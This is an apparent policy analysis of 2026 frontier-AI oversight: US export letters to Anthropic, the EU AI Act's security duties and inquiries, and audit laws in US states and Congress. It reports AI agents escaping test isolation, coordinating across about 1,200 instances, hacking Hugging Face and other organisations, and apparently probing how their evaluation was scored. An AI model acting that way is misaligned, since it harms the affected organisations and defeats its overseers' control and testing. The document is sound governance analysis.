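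The second provision fits only part of the order. The risk was plausible because a model that finds unknown software flaws would interest Chinese military intelligence, but the letter also applied to uses unrelated to that risk, such as a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 for spreadsheets. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the more basic question of whether giving someone access to the model counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the department needed to show that letting someone use Fable 5 "releases" the model. Users see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't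 a release unless it reveals the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also told companies that using software over the internet generally isn't an export.

The government's best reply is that distillation can extract some of what the weights contain from Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where an expert can reverse-engineer object code into something like the source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat every chat as one.

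Another theory, which Rozenshtein has raised, is that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such item.

The department's case was stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. According to Harvard Law Review, such access is probably a release. Congress seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use, since a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would add the power to control it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the department still treated employees' access as a possible deemed export in the June 26 letter.

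On June 18 members of the House wrote to Lutnick to question the order's legal basis. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) describes the order as a significant new use of export powers. Five days later Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable 5, sued to overturn the order. It argued partly that the department had exceeded its powers, and it also raised a version of the free-speech objection. The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which may leave a court with nothing to decide, much as happened in the *Bernstein* encryption case.

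### GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had shown the government the model beforehand and had planned to launch it for everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

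No one has reported an export letter to OpenAI, so the company was probably legally free to refuse. But refusing would have been risky two weeks after Anthropic had to shut down its best models. In July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the executive order's process.

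Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the case of GPT-5.6 showed OpenAI's releases needed approval too, so the government was not singling out Anthropic.

### The framework nobody has published

An official announced in early August that the voluntary framework was finished (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House had met its August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

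Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had previewed the unpublished rules with big developers but largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the rules to be published. A small developer that can't read the rules can't design its model or security around them, and may learn what the government wants only after spending its money on training.

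The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers that join may still share models with foreign governments. By early December, there was no public sign that the framework had been released.

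Anthropic has since put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. The public doesn't know whether the NSA designated it as a covered frontier model or whether officials asked for changes, so a smooth release could mean either that the framework is working well or that nobody is using it.

The administration has also added other voluntary arrangements. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Six companies had signed a separate accord with the White House, and on December 3 officials met them to set dates. By December 31, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Each will also aim to have an independent board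 committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These promises concern how companies control their models rather than which models they may release, so they don't replace the secret framework.

### Is this a licensing system?

The administration's executive order rules out mandatory licensing under its framework, and participation is voluntary. By the administration's account, the June letter was a separate response to one specific risk, under export powers the department already had, and the department withdrew it once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Asked about the lack of rules, Kessler said he expected more on frontier releases but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

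Under the definition of a licence used earlier, the four measures come out differently.

| Measure | Could the company lawfully go ahead without approval? | What could happen if it did |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule | No, for exports of covered weights | Export penalties, but the rule never took full effect |
| Framework under the executive order | Yes | Nothing under the order itself |
| Letter to Anthropic | No, for any foreign national | Civil and criminal penalties |
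| Request to OpenAI | Probably yes | Perhaps a letter like Anthropic's |

Only the letter to Anthropic stopped a release by law, and Anthropic got its models back through exemptions rather than the individual licences it had been told to apply for. Critics argue that the threat of another letter makes the voluntary steps compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step creates one. Kessler's remark about "tools" supports this reading. The evidence so far consists of one order and one request, both within two weeks, and a pattern is hard to establish while the framework and later reviews are secret.

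Critics with different politics agree that there is no standard for approving models. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, supports action against catastrophic AI risks. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which carries a note that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views, he wrote in June that not even the administration seemed to know what a company must do to get a model approved. He expected officials to answer "no" to every request until they had a standard. This was too pessimistic, since officials approved Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished. They did so without a published standard, and perhaps without any fixed one.

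Delay is expensive for developers because, as Ball explains, they earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 19-day suspension uses up about a sixth of it.

A company that disagrees with a decision also has few ways to challenge it. Nobody can enforce the executive order in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the general federal law on public comment and court review, so a challenger has to make a harder argument, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. There are fewer checks inside the government too. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler confirmed that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval and that this one had no interagency review. Imposing the requirement on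 two models worldwide was therefore procedurally easier than deciding a single application under it.

Without published criteria, officials can favour some companies over others and outsiders can't easily detect it. The worry is plausible because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned when the executive order came out that it could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee.

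In June, OpenAI received a request and restricted the release of GPT-5.6 for 12 days, while Anthropic received an order and Fable 5 was shut down. This difference doesn't prove favouritism, since it could be explained by Fable 5 already being on sale when GPT-5.6 wasn't. A published standard would let outsiders check whether officials were treating both companies alike.

### The case for acting fast

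The strongest argument for the June letter is its speed. Suppose Amazon's researchers had found a way to unlock all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities in a model that anyone could use. Criminals could have collected serious software flaws within days. Congress couldn't have passed a law that quickly, and an ordinary licensing regulation takes months to write. The government can restore access if a suspension turns out to be a mistake, but it can't reverse attacks that have already happened.

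Many of the critics accept some version of this. Ball considers the security concerns serious. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with a requirement to disclose the reasons and a right to challenge the restriction in court. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set by statute. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would give officials such emergency powers.

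The disagreement is mostly about what should follow the first emergency decision. An official who learns of a dangerous flaw on a Friday may need to act that evening without consulting anyone. But that urgency doesn't explain why a company should wait two weeks for a partial exemption, or why the government's reasons should still be secret after the danger has passed.

Officials also need to keep some information secret, since a public description of a jailbreak would teach people how to use it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and suggests making only some of the information public. The old encryption rules published the key lengths that triggered a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Regulators could likewise publish the level of hacking ability or computing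 power that triggers a review and keep the tests secret. However, a developer could train its model to score just below a public threshold. Under a similar proposal from Mayer Brown, BIS could use 0Y521, its temporary export-control category for newly controlled items, to publish the technical limits for every developer at once.

With a threshold, developers would know when to expect a review, but officials would still have to decide how bad a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model offline. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. The companies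 have an interest in a scale that rarely leads to a shutdown, so the government would need to test it and set the cut-off itself.

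## The European Union's AI Act: notification, security duties and inspection

The European Union's AI Act lets a company train and release a general-purpose model without asking permission. The developer of a very capable model must instead notify the European Commission, the Union's executive, and then assess the model's risks and protect it from theft. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

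### Which models the strict rules cover

The Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All of these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, defines this as a risk that arises from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The European Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

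The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A common estimate of this number is six times the model's parameter count times the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while one with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would need 1.08 × 10^25 and exceed it.

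The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks can start before training ends. According to *Article 52*, the European Commission's page on this procedure, the developer can include arguments that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the computing power used. If the Commission rejects them, the strict duties apply.

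The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its performance and number of users, according to EY (2025). This lets the Commission cover a dangerous model that took less computing power to train. A developer with new evidence can ask for a reassessment after six months. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office and can prompt a designation. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

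Article 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets out four duties for these models. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

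Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties. The Act relaxes some documentation rules for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

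The Act doesn't define "adequate" cybersecurity. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Under the Code, each developer sets a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do. The Code then lists measures for reaching the goal:

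- For the weights, the developer keeps a register of every device and location that stores them, encrypts them, and sets up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It uses confidential computing where appropriate and restricts entry to data centres.
- For interfaces, it approves each person and program with access to the weights and reviews the list at least every six months. It also checks the interface software for leaks and can limit how fast data comes out.
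- For insiders, it checks the backgrounds of people who could read or change the weights, and trains staff to recognise insider threats. It also runs models in isolated environments so that they are less able to copy themselves out.

Developers may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, and can phase the protections in as a model becomes more capable.

The Code names roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 should stop, namely criminal groups and insiders. A draft from March 2025 required at least SL3, but the final text lets each developer define its own security goal. A developer has to defend against state spies only if it expects them. A leading AI company could hardly claim not to expect them, but it could still plan for a weak version of the threat. The Code also sets no limit on how many people may copy the weights, so the AI Office would find it harder to show that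 a developer had let too many people do so.

A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public. METR (2025), which tests frontier models, includes this exemption in an example safety framework for developers. The American AI Diffusion rule had a similar exemption. But a model that is weaker overall might still be better at one dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen, so developers would need to compare the models on each dangerous skill separately.

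### Outside evaluators and reports

The Code requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model's systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. The developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the Code's risk assessment. The developer can also skip it after searching early and finding no qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so developers may need this second exception quite often.

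Developers send the AI Office three main kinds of document. The first is their framework for managing risk, which they review every year. The second is a report on each model, due by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the developer sends an interim report on time. The third is a report on any serious incident. The developer must send an initial report within five days of learning that someone has stolen the model's weights, or within two days if an incident involving the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

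Under the Code, developers must also not release a model if they judge its risks unacceptable by criteria they have written themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how a company must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for providing assurance. A clear division of responsibility makes it harder for managers to ignore a warning, but the people responsible still work for the company that wants to release the model.

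### Who signed, and what signing changes

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Article 55 binds Meta as well as the Code's signatories. Until the EU adopts a formal technical standard, a signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies. A company that hasn't signed has to show this another way and can expect more questions. But following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance, as Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* points out. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

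### What the Commission can do

| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Asking for documents and answers | Several rounds since August |
| Evaluation | Testing a model, or appointing experts to do it | None |
| Interim measures | Keeping a model off the market in an emergency | None |
| Corrective measures | Requiring changes, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | None |
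| Fine | Up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The 3 percent limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

When it evaluates a model, the Commission can demand much more than developers usually allow outside testers. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, lets it demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, and ask for at least as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the company to prepare for specific tests.

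The Commission chooses the outside experts. To judge their independence, it considers whether they share owners or staff with a developer, and any contracts they have had with developers during at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

The Commission has weaker powers to inspect the places where developers keep their weights. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes visits to premises and interviews with staff only for AI systems, such as chatbots built on a company's own model. For models, the Commission would have to rely on its right to access the computers that host them. It isn't clear how much that access would reveal about the locks, guards and staff vetting at a data centre outside the EU.

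### The first requests

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first letters. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

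The Commission began with the milder form of its power, in letters titled "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. The questions and answers about security aren't public, so outsiders still don't know which attackers each developer plans to stop.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. But the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

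On November 6 the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report incidents or the theft of model weights only works if the company notices them.

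The two companies had replied by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, people familiar with the matter said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

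### Do the rules apply before release?

The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption means the Commission has no authority over the summer's tests.

However, Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if the duties began only at release. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is easier to claim for a model that nobody outside the company has used than for one already on sale.

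If the lawyers are right, a developer could leave a nearly finished model poorly secured for months without breaching Article 55. A company could also train a powerful model outside Europe, use it only internally, perhaps to automate its own research, and never come under the duties. Under the Code, signatories should protect a model throughout its life cycle, but a voluntary code can't extend the Commission's legal powers.

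### Too burdensome, or too trusting?

Meta's objection to the Code is part of a wider complaint that Europe asks too much. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Developers must also answer to several regulators, and a small team that trains a model just above the threshold must assess many of the same risks as OpenAI.

However, the strict duties cover only the most capable models, whose developers can afford a security team, and the Act doesn't make these developers wait for approval. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the Code and California's law, so a developer could probably use one document for much of what each requires. The burden is harder to justify for a model that crosses the computing threshold but has no unusual abilities, and the right to contest the classification is meant for that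 case.

Other critics think the Act trusts developers too much. In an open letter to EU leaders, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Pentagon's experience supports their argument, since its auditors kept finding basic gaps at contractors that had vouched for their own security.

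A developer that lies to the Commission risks a fine, and employees can report violations through a confidential channel. The Commission can also demand a model's weights and test the model, but it hasn't yet done so and has few staff to do it. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe before the powers took effect, reported that 40 of the 140 staff in the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety. They could examine a few models a year in depth, especially with outside experts, but couldn't watch the security of every large developer as closely as the NRC watches reactors.

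### Can withdrawal replace permission?

AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen's view that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. Under the Act, the company decides whether to put the system on the market unless the Commission steps in.

Suppose a developer realises on January 1 that a training run will cross the threshold, and plans a release on June 1. It must notify the Commission by January 15. The Commission then has four and a half months to ask about security and test the model, if its powers apply before release. But under the Code, the full report on the model's risks isn't due until June 1, or about three weeks later if the developer submits an interim report.

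Withdrawal can work fairly well if the developer keeps the weights and sells access online. The Commission might find a serious problem in July and have the service shut down in Europe. People could have misused the model for a month by then, but the shutdown would stop further misuse through that service, at least by users in the EU. Waiting for evidence of harm before acting also lets harmless models reach customers without delay.

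If the developer publishes the weights on June 1, an order in July comes too late for the copies that people have already downloaded. European websites could stop offering the file, and companies would have to stop European sales of products built on the model, but these measures would limit ordinary commercial use more than criminal use.

The Commission's August regulation allows it to keep an unreleased model off the market in an emergency, before opening formal proceedings. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest. This is close to a veto over a single model, but the Commission has to discover the danger and build its case before the release date. Under a licensing law, the model would stay unpublished until the authority had decided.

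Withdrawing a model does not undo its theft, and a licence for release comes too late if the model is stolen during training. The Commission would have to check the developer's security soon after the notification in January, while the company could still fix a weakness. Its August questions about theft could be a first step towards such checks, but written answers can't show whether an intruder could get in.

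## Compulsory audits in American state laws and federal bills

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has passed two laws about who may audit AI, but neither makes a developer hire an auditor. A bill in Congress would require audits nationwide and, as introduced in July 2026, would override the Illinois requirement.

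### Three similar state laws

California enacted SB 53 in 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
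|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Who has the strictest duties | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
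| Security of weights | Developers describe and follow their own practices | Much the same as in California | The framework must cover cybersecurity |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws set a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states. But the state attorneys general are responsible for enforcing them. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the Illinois emergency management agency shares that job, and private citizens can't sue under the Illinois law.

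Illinois's law differs from those of the other two states mainly in requiring a yearly audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A company that first becomes large enough to need an audit after 2028 has 90 days to hire an auditor. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits from 2026.

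A compliance audit can only be as demanding as the rules it checks, and developers write many of those rules. If a company promises in its framework to protect its weights against ordinary criminals, and does so, the auditor can report that it complied even if a foreign intelligence agency could easily steal them. The auditor would still catch a company that promised strong security and didn't provide it, a problem government auditors kept finding at defence contractors.

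Illinois also requires developers to send the emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The requirement covers models that a company has never released, which lawyers think may fall outside the European rules.

### California's rules for auditors

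On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, called "independent verification organizations". By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for receiving the designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets developers pay these organisations at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency's grounds for withdrawing a designation must include lapses in the auditor's cybersecurity, which is sensible because an auditor's systems might be easier to break into than a developer's.

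Developers don't have to use these organisations. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law does give developers an incentive, because if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, although a good audit doesn't settle the case.

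An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards and "advanced safety standards" for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no commission, and working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards instead.

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" audits, which SB 813 defines as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because a state board already regulates them.

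The legislature also weakened one of the independence rules. Earlier versions, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the developer soon after the audit therefore has a reason to be lenient, though the agency could treat that hope as one of the conflicts of interest that the law still bans.

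Illinois developers will need their first audits a year before California's registry has to open. California could learn from those audits when it writes its detailed rules, but the first auditors will start work before its registry opens and probably before it has designated any organisations.

### What an auditor would need to see

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers. Miles Brundage, who founded the non-profit, also led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

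| The developer's claim | What the auditor could do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only 20 people can copy the weights | Compare the list with the system's actual permissions, then try to copy a dummy file from another engineer's account | Security settings, access logs, a staff account |
| The model gives little help with biological weapons | Repeat some of the tests, look for discarded results, and confirm that customers get the version tested | Test records and the model without its filters |
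| Managers delay a release if the risk is too high | Trace a past decision from the test results to the final approval | Messages, minutes and private interviews |
| The company notices when its own AI agents misbehave | Stage a suspicious action and see whether anyone responds | Internal logs and permission to run the exercise |

An auditor with only an ordinary customer account could see how the model answers, but not who can copy the weights or whether a manager overruled the safety team. Private interviews with employees matter because some problems never reach the official record. At Boeing, several employees knew about a simulator test in which a pilot responded too slowly, but the aviation regulator didn't.

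The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would require developers to give auditors prompt access to all the materials, records, staff and systems they reasonably need. To protect its secrets, a developer could make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These limits reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to preserve what the auditor saw for later review.

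Yearly audits also leave long gaps. A developer may release several models in a year, and auditors in January can't test a model that the developer trains in June. They can examine the procedures the developer will use for the June model, but someone has to check later that the developer followed them.

### What outsiders have reviewed so far

None of these compulsory audits has taken place yet. Outsiders have carried out narrower reviews of frontier developers, and these give some idea of what an audit would involve.

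In the most detailed investigation, METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In August it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without access to OpenAI's internal records.

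METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. METR analysed the incident with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Using AI made sense with so many messages to read, but the investigators depended on the company they were investigating for an expensive tool, and a model might overlook misbehaviour that other models in its family are prone to. An auditor with its own budget could repeat part of the analysis with another developer's model.

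METR reviewed one incident after it had happened. The review didn't establish whether OpenAI's security met a standard, and it didn't show that the weights were safe from theft.

METR did something closer to an audit in 2025, when it reviewed a report by Anthropic arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. This kind of review is useful because the developer has to set out its full argument and the reviewer can challenge it, but this one depended on Anthropic's willingness to take part.

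### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that month that his company would match the commitment.

An evaluator who works inside the company can follow a model from training to release and notice when the company departs from its procedures between formal audits. The NRC has inspectors at nuclear plants for the same reason, although at Davis-Besse they failed to recognise the warning signs. Embedded evaluators will also get to know the company's staff well, and under a voluntary arrangement the company can end the visit. They would be more useful if they could report a serious concern to the government without the company's permission.

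On September 29, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused mainly on measures such as internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. The companies are supposed to have outside auditors by December 31, 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement starts.

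The accord could give developers and auditors useful practice, but a company faces no legal penalty for hiring a weak auditor or replacing a strict one. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so its signature does less to bring frontier models under outside scrutiny than the other five signatures do.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), they developed it as part of a broader plan called the Great American AI Act. The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department to write the detailed rules and oversee the auditors.

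The bill has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the tiers below it. The bill measures revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
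| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether the safety measures are adequate |

The federal bill's large tier would include some companies that are exempt from the strictest state duties. A company that had spent $2 billion on training but had only $30 million in annual revenue would be far below the states' revenue threshold. Its three-year revenue of $90 million would still put it in the large tier.

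The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially followed its framework, describes any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

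The assessment of very large developers, unlike the compliance audit, covers whether their measures are good enough. Only organisations licensed by the Under Secretary may carry it out. These verifiers report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer cannot soften it first. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

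Suppose a verifier reports on March 1 that a developer guards its model weights poorly. The developer has until March 15 to describe how it will respond. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate, and the developer must send that judgment to the Under Secretary by March 31. A late or dishonest answer could cost the developer up to $1 million a day, but the bill doesn't penalize a developer that answers on time and declines to fix the problem. The Under Secretary could change this by setting minimum requirements for the framework, which developers must follow.

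How much the bill improves security would also depend on those minimum requirements. Each framework must cover cybersecurity for unpublished weights, but the bill doesn't specify what kind of attacker the defences should withstand. The Under Secretary could require something like one of RAND's security levels. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to their weights within 72 hours.

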